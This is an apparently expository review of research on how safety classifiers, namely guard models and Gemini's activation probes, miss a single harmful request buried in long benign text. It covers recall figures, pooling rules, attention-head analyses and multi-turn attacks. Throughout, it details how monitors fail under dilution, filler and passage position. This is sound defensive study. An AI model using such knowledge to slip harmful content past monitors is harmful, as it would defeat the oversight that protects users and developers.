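A safety classifier that labels a whole transcript doesn't have to find every harmful sentence. Suppose a model has an independent 50% chance of noticing each one. It will notice at least one of ten harmful sentences 99.9% of the time, but if there is only one, it will miss it half the time. So a model with low recall in the list test can still label transcripts almost perfectly if the harm occurs often enough. The dog message occurs only once and makes up 0.3% of the 32,000-token transcript, less than the lowest harmful share in the study.

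False alarms, by contrast, matter more for a single verdict on the whole conversation. Qwen-2.5 had the lowest false alarm rate in the baseline, 13% on toxic comments. If a developer used it to check each sentence separately and flagged any conversation with a sentence it labeled toxic, they would have a 94% chance of flagging a harmless conversation of 20 sentences, assuming independent errors. Reading the sentences together might reduce this, but every list in the study contained some harm, so the results can't show how often the models would flag an entirely harmless one.

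The filler probably made the task harder than reading an ordinary chat. The harmless sentences came from the same datasets as the harmful ones, so they could include near misses like the headline about the vandals, which are much easier to mistake for hate speech than advice on pruning is. But Ghorbanpour and Fraser point out that unconnected sentences may be easier to judge because the model doesn't have to follow a conversation.

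The biggest obstacle to applying the results to safety classifiers is the choice of models. All three are small general-purpose models given a prompt and a few examples. A guard model is trained on many labeled conversations, and its developers can set its threshold for an acceptable rate of false alarms. It may well lose less recall on long inputs, but if its training conversations were short, it could also have learned to rely on harm making up a large part of the input.

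## Guard models tested with one harmful passage in up to 32,000 words

LongGuard, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, tests guard models, which are trained specifically as safety classifiers. Each model gives a whole text a single label. The unsafe texts contain one short harmful passage in harmless filler. The team measures how often the models still label these texts "unsafe" as their length grows from 256 to 32,768 words.

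### The test set

The passages come from 17 public benchmarks for guard models. They include plain requests for harmful help, jailbreak attempts, toxic messages from real chats and harmful chatbot answers, as well as harmless examples. Most are short, with average lengths in the source collections ranging from 8 to 182 words for user prompts and from 60 to 272 words for chatbot responses.

For filler, the team cut text from half a million English Wikipedia articles into chunks of at most 2,048 characters. A set of guard models then classified each chunk twice, once as a user's prompt and once as a chatbot's response, and the team discarded any chunk that any model labeled unsafe in either role. This keeps harmful text out of the filler, but it also selects text that guard models are especially likely to label safe, which may push a verdict toward "safe" more strongly than an ordinary page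 would.

The inputs come in eight lengths, each double the one before. The harmful or safe passage appears at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Every passage is paired once with randomly chosen filler and once with filler on a similar topic. That makes 30,400 inputs, with 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe ones at each length. At roughly four tokens for every three English words, the longest inputs come to about 44,000 tokens.

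Each input is a single prompt or a single response to a user's question. Nothing marks where the filler ends and the harmful passage begins, whereas a real transcript has a marker at the start of every turn.

### How far recall fell

These are the results for seven of the guards, one of them in two modes, in percent:

| Guard model | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False positives, 256 words | False positives, 32,768 words | Unparseable outputs, 32,768 words |
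|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 43.1 | 39.7 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 7.9 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 15.3 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 56.5 | 44.5 | 39.3 | 31.1 | 10.3 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
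| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 22.2 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 6.5 |

The full table has 15 rows for 13 models. Two Qwen guards appear twice because they have a third label, "controversial", which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). Across the 15 rows, unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Counting each model once, with the two Qwen guards in strict mode, average recall fell from 76% to 25%.

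WildGuard did worst, flagging 2 of the 2,200 unsafe inputs at the longest length. But about 40% of its outputs at that length were unparseable, meaning they didn't follow the required format and contained no usable label. Chen and colleagues count an unparseable output as a miss if the input was unsafe and a false alarm if it was safe, which is why WildGuard's false positives seem to rise. This failure is less dangerous than a clear "safe" because software can detect a malformed answer and send the conversation to another classifier. But unparseable outputs don't explain all of WildGuard's misses. Even if every one had come from an unsafe input, WildGuard would still have labeled almost a third of the unsafe inputs safe. LlamaGuard3 had no unparseable outputs at the longest length, so all its misses there were unsafe inputs that it labeled safe.

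GPT-OSS-SafeGuard held up best and hardly changed before 16,384 words. It is the largest model in the test, but size can't be the whole explanation, because PolyGuard came second with 7 billion parameters. Two models that write out their reasoning before the verdict still declined sharply, GuardReasoner-8B from 88% to 45% and NemotronReasoning-4B from 77% to 15%.

Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, which is not quite right. NemotronGuardV2 fell to 17% at 4,096 words and then rose to 25%, while its false positives fell slightly. Between the last two lengths, NemotronGuardV3 also gained 2.8 points and LlamaGuard4 gained 0.3. Chen and colleagues don't explain the recovery.

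ShieldGemma's zero recall scores may have nothing to do with dilution. Google built the guard on Gemma 2, which has a context length of 8,192 tokens according to the report *Gemma 2* (2024), and an input of 16,384 words is far over this limit. However, an input of 4,096 words fits, and recall had already dropped from 41% to 7% at that length.

### A real loss or a higher threshold

The false-positive rate fell by only 1.3 points on average, and Chen and colleagues conclude that long inputs mainly weaken the detection of unsafe content. But the rate fell in all 11 rows without many unparseable outputs, by about 8 points on average. These guards flagged both safe and unsafe content less often, as they would with a higher threshold.

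The list test left open whether filler makes harm harder to recognize or only makes a model flag inputs less readily. The two modes of Qwen3Guard-Gen allow a rough answer, because they work like two thresholds on one model. In strict mode at 32,768 words, it caught 33% of unsafe inputs with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. In loose mode at 256 words, it caught 57% with a false-positive rate of 3.6%. At roughly equal false-positive rates, recall was therefore at least 23 points lower on the long inputs. Recall in strict mode fell by 54 points, so up to 31 of those points could come from the model flagging less readily, which a developer could in principle correct with a lower threshold for long inputs. The remaining 23 or more points reflect a reduced ability to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

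These false-positive rates don't resemble what a developer would see in public use, because the safe examples include collections designed to look dangerous, such as innocent questions with alarming words.

### Separating dilution from length

To separate the effect of a falling harmful share from that of length, Chen and colleagues made 8,800 further inputs in which copies of the harmful passage fill the whole text. The message about poisoning the dog, for example, would appear hundreds of times in a row. The text is as long as before, but the harmful share stays at 100%. Average unsafe recall was as follows:

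| Input | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage in benign filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| The harmful passage repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

If the loss with repeated passages measures the effect of length, length accounts for 18 of the 51 points and dilution for the other 33, or about two thirds. Dilution also affects short texts, since at 256 words (the first column), less than a page, recall was already 9 points lower with benign filler than with repetition.

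This is the best available evidence that dilution, and not just length, makes guard models miss harm. How much each contributes is less certain. Repeating the same request hundreds of times gives a guard hundreds of chances to detect it, which could hide part of the effect of length. But such text is so odd that it could cause failures of its own. A long text that is harmful throughout without repeating itself would be a fairer control.

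A few models that failed completely may also account for much of the length effect. If ShieldGemma and WildGuard started near the average of 85% and failed completely on the longest repeated texts, as they did with filler, these two alone would account for about 13 of the 18 points. The attention analysis below also suggests that length alone had little effect on some of the other guards. Du and colleagues found that length alone caused losses in general-purpose models doing reasoning tasks, so some effect on guards would not be surprising, but it may be small in models working within their limits.

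Chen and colleagues also grouped the inputs with filler by how much of the text was harmful. When the harmful passage made up at least half of the text, the guards caught 74% of harmful prompts and 84% of harmful responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 32% and 34%. The dog message, at 0.3% of a 32,000-token transcript, would fall in the second group. This comparison is less informative than the control because the inputs with the smallest harmful shares are also the longest.

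### Filler as evidence of safety

The control doesn't show whether the harmful passage loses influence only because it is a small part of the text or also because the filler counts as evidence for "safe". The second effect would help explain why guard models lose so much more than the small model in Liu's retrieval test, where neutral filler did almost no harm.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It studies chatbots that look up documents and add them to the user's question before answering. The paper compares five models' verdicts on 6,795 harmful queries with and without the five Wikipedia documents that a search program ranked highest for each query. Three were Llama Guard models, and two were OpenAI's general GPT-oss models with instructions to act as guards. Adding the documents changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average,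 and 72% of those changes were from a correct "unsafe" to a wrong "safe". For Llama Guard 4, 24% of the verdicts changed, about nine in ten of them for the worse.

The team repeated the test with 1,569 safe queries that look harmful. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but this time two thirds of the changes were corrections, so false positives fell. Harmless documents moved the verdict toward "safe" whether the query was harmful or not. The researchers call this a benign-context bias and suggest that guards may have learned to associate informational text with safe content. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five models, but for four of the five, a larger fraction of the remaining changes were mistakes.

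The two studies seem to disagree on the effect of length. She and colleagues found that a single document caused most of the changes in verdict and that going from one to ten added few, so they doubt that the amount of text is the main cause. In LongGuard, recall kept falling up to 32,768 words. Part of the difference comes from what each team counted. A change in verdict can be a correction or a mistake, and the proportion of mistakes rose between one document and ten, from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3 and from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4. The number of misses could therefore grow while the number of changes stayed nearly level. Some models in LongGuard also lost recall early. LlamaGuard3 lost 28 of its 52 points before the text reached 1,024 words.

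She and colleagues still found a much smaller effect on Llama Guard 3 than LongGuard did, possibly because of the layout. They joined the query to the documents with a standard template, which may have made it easier for the guard to distinguish the user's part, whereas LongGuard places the passage within running text. If so, the turn markers in a real transcript could help a classifier in the same way.

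### Position and topic

LongGuard's guard models, unlike the models in the list test, detected the harmful passage better at the start or end of the text than in the middle, mainly when the text was long. For prompts, recall was 7 points higher at the start or end than at the three middle positions when the text had 256 words, and 31 points higher at 16,384 words. For responses, the gap grew from almost nothing to 18 points over the same range.

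In responses, recall was highest at every length when the harmful passage came at the start, and the end was no better than the middle once the text was long. In prompts, recall was good at both ends up to 16,384 words, but at 32,768 words recall at the end fell from 55% to 31%. This weakens the expectation that a classifier in a live chat is fairly safe from dilution because the newest message always comes last. But the comparison is loose, since the end of one very long prompt is different from a short new turn with its own marker.

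The effect of position also differed widely between models. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, the gap between the edges and the middle was 44 points for NemotronReasoning and 38 for GuardReasoner. Li and colleagues describe reasoning models as nearly immune to position bias, but that does not hold for these two small guards, which both reason before they answer. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard varied little across positions.

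In LongGuard, recall was slightly higher, by 2 to 4 points, when the filler was on a topic related to the harmful passage. This held at every length and for all but one of the guards. The result was unexpected because retrieval tests suggest that harmless talk about poisons should interfere with a request to poison a dog more than talk about roses does. Chen and colleagues call the effect priming. They think text on a risky subject makes the model more sensitive to risk, so the harmful passage needs less influence of its own to be flagged.

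She et al. saw the opposite tendency. For most of their models, related documents changed more verdicts than random ones, though the difference was small and reversed for Llama Guard 4 when it judged queries. Together, the two results give no reason to expect topic to matter much. The priming result also covers only unsafe inputs, so related filler might make guards more likely to flag any conversation, including harmless ones about poison.

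### Real conversations as filler

Encyclopedia articles make odd company for a chat message, so Chen and colleagues reran the test with other filler. They drew 800 passages from the test set and surrounded each of them with real chats from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, then with computer code, and then with Chinese Wikipedia text. Average unsafe recall for six guards was as follows, in percent:

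| Filler | 256 words | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7 | 59.3 | 44.0 | 30.3 | 27.3 |
| Code | 83.7 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 49.0 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7 | 63.7 | 51.0 | 44.3 | 38.7 |

With English Wikipedia as filler, the same six guards averaged 79% recall at the shortest length and 29% at the longest. Real conversations reduced recall to about the same level as encyclopedia text did. Each guard judged only about 50 unsafe passages per length here, so differences of a few points between kinds of filler mean little, but a drop of 41 points is much larger than that. If some of the chats were themselves harmful, that would have raised recall.

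Surrounding the harmful passage with code reduced detection less, perhaps because an English sentence stands out among lines of code. If detection depends this much on how the passage differs from the text around it, conversation is the worst of the three kinds of surrounding text, and it is also the one relevant to chatbots.

Even the inputs that use real chats are synthetic, because the team inserted the harmful passage into unrelated conversations. In a natural chat, the user might lead up to the request, the chatbot would answer it, and both might refer to it later, giving the classifier more evidence. Or the user might choose the earlier turns to make the request look innocent. The test also contains only passages that can be labelled on their own. Its recall figures therefore don't apply to cases like the slug pellets, the dog's favourite food and the neighbours' holiday, where harm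 arises only from several turns together.

### From attention to the verdict

To find out why recall falls, Chen and colleagues examined the internal workings of six guards: LlamaGuard3, two Nemotron guards, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen and YuFeng-XGuard. All six can attend to the full text in every layer. The analysis leaves out GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the most robust guard, so it can't explain that guard's robustness.

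The team measured how much of the attention from the last input token, where the model produces its verdict, went to the harmful passage, to the filler, and to everything else, such as the instructions and formatting marks. Averaged over all heads and layers, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and the longest inputs, while attention to the filler rose.

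That is a large drop, but for a passage of fixed length, the harmful share falls much more, by a factor of 128 over the same range, so the guards clearly pick the passage out from the filler. In the simple formula for a single head, a fourfold drop for a 100-word passage corresponds to a score advantage of about 4.7, which makes a harmful word count for as much as 110 words of filler. Real guards average over many heads, so this figure only indicates the rough scale.

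A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the token with the highest score is its most likely answer. The team subtracted the logit for "safe" from the logit for "unsafe", so a positive margin means that "unsafe" scored higher. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average margin on harmful inputs shrank in all six guards. In several of them it fell below zero, so the typical verdict became "safe".

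When the passage was repeated, attention to harmful text rose with length, almost inevitably, because all of the text was harmful. The margins are more informative. They did not shrink in any systematic way, and in most of the six guards they stayed level or grew slightly. Chen and colleagues say the control shows no drop in recall without dilution. That fits the margins in these six models, but not the average over all the guards, which fell by 18 points. The most likely explanation is that much of the length effect comes from models outside the six.

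The team then checked whether attention, margin and recall vary together, using the average values for each of the six guards at each of the eight lengths (48 data points). A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third, here the logarithm of length, can predict.

| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation, controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the passage and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
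| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention to the passage and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

All three partial correlations are statistically significant, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Margin and recall are correlated almost by definition, since the sign of the margin decides the verdict. The 48 points come from only six models, so they aren't independent. And because longer inputs contained more filler, controlling for length also removes most of the variation in dilution. Much of the remaining correlation probably comes from differences between models, with guards that attend more to the harmful passage also catching more harm at a given length. Those guards could be better for some other reason, such as better training. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with their explanation, not as proof of cause.

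### The few heads that find the passage

In the six guards, the 5% of attention heads that attended most to the harmful passage accounted for between 28% and 52% of all the attention it received. To find heads that respond specifically to the passage, the team divided each head's attention per token of passage by its attention per token of filler. They ranked the heads by this ratio at each of the eight lengths and kept the 5% with the best average rank. Most of these heads are between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers.

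*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar pattern in general-purpose models, where around 5% of attention heads copy requested facts out of a long text. These retrieval heads exist before any fine-tuning, and later versions of a model keep using the same ones.

Guard models also seem to inherit the heads that attend most to the harmful passage. Chen and colleagues compared each guard with the general-purpose model its developers had started from. The ranking of heads by attention to the passage was similar in both, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.96 at the longest length. But the guards' selected heads gave the passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the original models' selected heads did. Safety training had strengthened existing heads, which supports the idea that training can work against dilution.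 It also leaves room for improvement, since these developers mostly trained their guards on short texts.

### What happens when the researchers intervene

To test whether lost attention causes the misses, which correlations can't show, the team also changed what the guards could attend to in harmful inputs of 8,192 words and longer. The six guards caught 47.8% of these inputs with everything visible and 70.2% when they could see only the harmful passage and the template around it. When the team hid the passage and showed an equal amount of filler instead, the guards flagged 24.0%.

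The first comparison is strong evidence that filler causes misses, because the passage is the same in both conditions. The third condition shows that not just any shortening helps. However, Liu found that hiding harmless filler while leaving its position numbers in place could badly damage a model's performance. If LongGuard's version leaves the same gaps, the true benefit of removing the filler may be larger than 22 points.

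The 24% flag rate is puzzling because the harmful passage was hidden in that condition and the remaining encyclopedia text had passed a strict filter. The gaps may have caused false flags, or the user's harmful question may have remained visible when the passage was a chatbot's response. Either way, some of the 70.2% may not reflect detection of the passage. The baseline is also higher than expected, since these six guards average at most about 40% over the same lengths in the main results. The intervention probably used different samples or another way of reading the verdict, so the differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the flag rates themselves.

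In a second intervention, the team multiplied the last token's attention to the harmful passage in the selected heads by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled the weights to add up to one again. With the factor of 8, a head that had given the passage 10% of its attention would give it 47%. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change to an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

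This shows that increasing these heads' attention to the passage makes the guards more likely to answer "unsafe", and that larger increases have a larger effect. The comparison with random heads is weaker evidence that the selected heads are special, because a random head usually gives the passage so little attention that multiplying it by eight still leaves it small.

The effect is also small. Multiplying attention to the passage by 8 in the heads that matter most should roughly make up for the 3- to 5-fold drop in average attention, but it recovered only 6.4 points, compared with 22 for hiding the filler. Weak attention from the last token to the passage is therefore one cause of the misses, but probably not the main one. The filler could also act through the other 95% of heads, or through earlier tokens, since every word of the passage draws on the filler before it. And if the guard treats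 harmless text as evidence of safety, increasing attention to the passage doesn't remove that evidence.

Switching retrieval heads off, instead of sharpening them, would help to settle this. When Wu and colleagues switched off the strongest retrieval heads in several models, about 5% of all heads, every model's score on a hidden-fact test fell below 50. Switching off random heads lowered scores far less. LongGuard reports no such test for guard models. If guard models still labeled short harmful texts "unsafe" with their retrieval heads switched off, they must be able to detect harm by another route, and sharpening those heads could repair only part of the damage.

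## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini and the choice of pooling rule

A guard model combines the evidence in a conversation through its own attention, so its developers can't easily set how much each passage counts. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, the lists of numbers that the chatbot's own model computes for each token. The probe scores every token, and its developers can set how much each passage counts by choosing the pooling rule that turns those scores into one verdict. If they change only the rule and keep the model and text the same, any change in detection must come from the pooling.

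*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini. The probes add very little computation because they use activations that Gemini already computes to answer the user.

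### From token scores to one verdict

The probes use activations from one layer about halfway through the model. The simplest probe scores each token by multiplying its activations by learned weights and adding up the products. The others first pass the activations through a small neural network, then give each token one score per "head", typically with 10 or 20 heads. A probe flags the prompt if the score pooled across tokens is above a threshold.

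Let vⱼ be the score of token j in a prompt of n tokens. Attention pooling also uses a second learned score, uⱼ, which determines how much token j counts. For a single head, the main pooling rules are:

| Pooling rule | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n |
| Attention | Σ exp(uⱼ)·vⱼ / Σ exp(uⱼ), with both sums over all tokens |
| Maximum | max(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ) |
| Rolling windows | the highest value, over all positions t, of Σ exp(uⱼ)·vⱼ / Σ exp(uⱼ), with both sums over the ten tokens ending at t |

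Kramár and colleagues' maximum rule, MultiMax, takes the maximum separately for each head and adds up the results. Their rolling rule builds on *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which used the highest plain average over any window. Kramár and colleagues instead weighted the average in each window by attention.

Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens that score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is (50 × 10 − 50 × 1) / 100 = 4.5, and the probe flags it. The mean falls to the threshold when the prompt reaches 550 tokens, about a page of text. In a prompt of a million tokens, it is about −0.9995, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. The maximum token score is 10 at any length, and so is the highest mean score over a ten-token window.

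These last two rules give different scores when a single harmless token scores +10 by mistake. The maximum is again 10, so the probe raises a false alarm. With equal weights, the best window containing that token averages (10 − 9) / 10 = 0.1, which is just above the threshold, so a slightly higher threshold would prevent the false alarm.

Attention pooling falls between the mean and the maximum. In the example, the pooled score stays above 0 as long as the request receives more than one eleventh of the total weight. If each harmful token's u exceeds that of a filler token by a, then a must exceed about 3.0 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens and about 7.6 in a prompt of a million. Training a probe only on short prompts does little to push a toward the larger value.

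All these rules work in a live chat without going back to earlier tokens. For attention pooling, the probe only has to store the current average A and the sum Z of the weights so far. When a new token arrives with score v and weight exp(u), the average becomes

A + (v − A) · exp(u) / (Z + exp(u)).

A long run of harmless tokens can therefore lower the average, whereas a running maximum never falls. If a user made the request in the example at the start of a chat, a mean probe would flag it immediately, but its score would fall below the threshold after 500 more harmless tokens.

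### Requests inside 900,000 tokens of code

Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short inputs. The listed training set has 1,928 short attacks (under 10,000 tokens each), 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The team also set each probe's threshold on short prompts that appeared in neither training nor testing.

The team made long benign inputs by having Gemini recall public code repositories related to ordinary coding questions, then placing the code before or after the question. These inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team built the long attacks similarly, placing the harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. A 100-token request would make up about 0.01% of such an input, much less than the harmful share of LongGuard's longest texts.

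These are the error rates for most of the classifiers, in percent. The short benign prompts here are ordinary coding prompts.

| Classifier | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | False positives, short benign | False positives, long benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
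| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Rolling windows (the selected probe) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 1.1 | 82.1 |
| Attention probe, maximum at test time | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 44.0 |
| Mean probe, running average at test time | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 13.5 |
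| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The mean probe flagged 0.9% of the long attacks and 0.5% of the long benign inputs, so it barely distinguished harmful long inputs from benign ones. Lowering the threshold would probably not help. In the worked example, the request raises the mean of a million-token prompt by about 0.0006, and ordinary differences between codebases would be much larger.

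The attention probe might do better with a lower threshold for long inputs, since it raised no false alarms on them. The published results don't show how many of the harmful inputs it missed would be caught with a lower threshold.

The selected probe used rolling windows and missed 3.0% of the long attacks. The percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, of which this probe would have missed 7 and the attention probe 203.

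Changing the pooling rule after training also greatly reduced misses on long attacks. When the team trained an attention probe as usual but used the maximum at test time, misses fell from 87.9% to zero. For the mean probe, the team replaced the mean at test time with the highest value of a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and misses fell from 99.1% to 1.7%. The signs of harm were evidently still present in Gemini's activations, but the original pooling rules had diluted them by averaging.

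If Gemini, like most chatbots, computes each token's activations from only that token and earlier ones, a request at the start of the prompt has the same activations even when a million tokens of code follow it. Code before the request could change them. The paper doesn't break down its results by the request's position, but the selected probe misses so few requests that earlier code probably doesn't have a large effect on detection.

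The probe results are a cleaner demonstration of dilution than the experiments on guard models, where filler may affect the verdict in several ways, although they concern a simpler mechanism. In a probe's pooling step, filler can affect the result only through the score and weight that each token contributes, so the developer can see exactly how the filler outweighs the request.

The last three rows of the table show language models given a fixed prompt to classify the input. Flash Lite, the cheapest, missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones. Flash and Pro missed a slightly smaller share of long attacks than of short ones. The long and short attacks use different requests, so small differences between these columns mean little, but neither Flash nor Pro shows any sign of the collapse that LongGuard found in most guard models at a twentieth of this length. Their contrast with Flash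 Lite supports the expectation that long inputs hurt small classifiers more than large ones. The results also show that a language model can flag a single harmful request among nearly a million tokens, at least when the rest is code.

### Why the maximum raises more false alarms

The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long benign inputs. Its false-positive rate on short coding prompts was 1.1%.

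As with the long harmless chats discussed earlier, more text means more chances of a false alarm. Suppose that each harmless window has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, and that the errors are independent. The probability that none of N windows does so is (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million, the chance is 0.01% for a 1,000-token prompt, which contains 100 separate ten-token windows, and 9.5% for a million-token prompt.

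In real text the windows are not independent. Neighbouring rolling windows share nine of their ten tokens, and code is full of repetition, such as licence notices and standard import lines. If a licence notice doesn't trigger the probe the first time, it probably won't the fiftieth time either. If all windows always gave the same result, the risk would stay at p however long the text was. Correlation therefore makes false alarms on long inputs rarer than the formula predicts for the same p. It also concentrates them on certain users. Someone who works in network defence may trigger a cyberattack probe repeatedly, while most people never do.

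The formula gives a rough estimate of the correlation. The 20-head MultiMax probe's false positive rate rose from 1.1% on short prompts to 82% on long ones, as it would if each long input were about 150 independent short prompts. The selected probe's rate rose from 0.7% to 1.2%, which corresponds to fewer than two independent prompts, although the long inputs were probably hundreds of times as long as the short ones. Presumably, most of the selected probe's false alarms come from the user's question, and another repository of ordinary code adds hardly any risk.

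*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for attention inside language models. In its analysis, the highest score among distracting passages grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the effective number of distractors, which can be much smaller than the number of tokens. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100,000 is about 4.4 above. A threshold for very long inputs would then have to be higher than one for short inputs, but not enormously higher.

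MultiMax has another problem, because each head picks its own token. One head may respond to a word near the start and another to a function name half a million tokens later, and the probe adds the two scores as if they belonged to the same request. Each head's maximum tends to rise with length, and a probe with 20 heads adds up more of these maxima. This may explain why doubling the number of heads made the probe so much worse.

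A stricter threshold removes many of the false alarms, but applying it at all lengths means missing more short attacks. Kramár and colleagues selected probes and thresholds again, giving misses only a fifth of their earlier weight. For the attention probe that uses the maximum at test time, false positives on long inputs fell from 44% to 3.8%, and misses on long attacks rose only from zero to 2.2%. But misses on short attacks rose from 8.4% to 24.1%. A threshold that increased with length could avoid most of these extra misses, because short prompts don't need the stricter setting, but the team didn't test one.

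Under the stricter setting, the selected probe missed 10.0% of long attacks and flagged 0.4% of long benign inputs. The plain attention probe missed 92.2% of the attacks and flagged none of the benign inputs.

### How the overall score treats long attacks

The team ranked the classifiers by a weighted average of all their error rates. A false positive on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed harmful request, since harmful requests are rare and wrongly blocking a user is a serious error. False positives on benign questions about security count least, because the team accepts blocking some of them.

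On this measure, the attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks has an error of 3.5%. The basic MultiMax probe, which missed one long attack in 231, has a higher error of 5.4%, mainly because it flagged 7.8% of the long benign inputs. When misses count a fifth as much, the attention probe scores 0.94%, close to the selected probe's 0.88%, although it misses nine times as many long attacks. A probe can thus have a low overall error while missing most long attacks, so anyone choosing a classifier for long chats needs to see the results on long inputs separately.

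The error bars are also wide. The team trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. To estimate how much luck this involved, they simulated repeating the whole procedure. The selected probe beat the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of the simulations, so it is well established that rolling windows do better than ordinary attention pooling on this mix of tests. But the selected probe beat the other leading designs only about half the time. One of these, which uses rolling windows in training and MultiMax at test time, had a slightly lower overall error, but the team passed it over because its results varied more between training runs.

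The difference between the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash on long attacks is also uncertain. It comes to 7 misses against 14.

### Training on long inputs

The attention probe failed on long attacks largely because it had not been trained on long inputs. When Kramár and colleagues added them to its training, it missed 1.3% of long attacks, down from 87.9%, with a false-positive rate of 1.2% on long benign inputs. A probe that takes a weighted average over 900,000 tokens can therefore learn to give a short request enough weight. In the worked example, the probe would have to raise *a* from about 3 to about 7.6, and the fixed bounds on attention scores discussed earlier would not necessarily prevent this.

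This is the best evidence so far that training on long inputs can remove much of the loss from dilution. But the result is for a small probe, and a guard model has many layers in which filler can affect the verdict. The long training inputs may also have come from the same process as the test inputs, with requests placed among code repositories. In that case, 1.3% would be too optimistic for other kinds of long input, such as a months-long chat. The published percentages for this probe also don't match the numbers of test inputs that fit the other rows, so the test sets may have differed slightly.

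The extra training cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs. A long input has up to a million tokens, each with its own activations, and the full set of activations doesn't fit into the memory of Google's specialised chips. The team had to write software that kept moving data in and out of that memory. Changing the pooling rule achieved a similar result without the extra training.

The team also looked for new probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe. The team picked two for comparison, and both had evolved to use a form of the maximum. The final one takes the highest and lowest values of each feature across the text, and it missed 4.8% of long attacks with 1.7% false positives on long inputs.

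This design's weights were trained only on short inputs, as Kramár and colleagues say, but AlphaEvolve used some long inputs to decide which designs to keep, so the design was partly fitted to long text. It also held up less well under the stricter setting, where it missed 30.3% of long attacks. The selected probe's result is therefore better evidence that a suitable pooling rule lets a probe trained on short prompts work on long ones.

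### Attacks over several turns

Rolling windows helped much less with multi-turn attacks. These are synthetic conversations in which the user starts with harmless or ambiguous security questions and gradually moves to openly malicious ones. The selected probe missed 26.3% of them, compared with 35.9% for the plain attention probe and 13.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Dilution doesn't explain most of the misses on multi-turn attacks. Training the attention probe on long inputs nearly eliminated its misses on long attacks but reduced its miss rate on multi-turn attacks only from 35.9% to 29.3%. The narrow window isn't an obvious cause either, because the activations of its ten tokens already reflect whatever information Gemini has retained from earlier turns.

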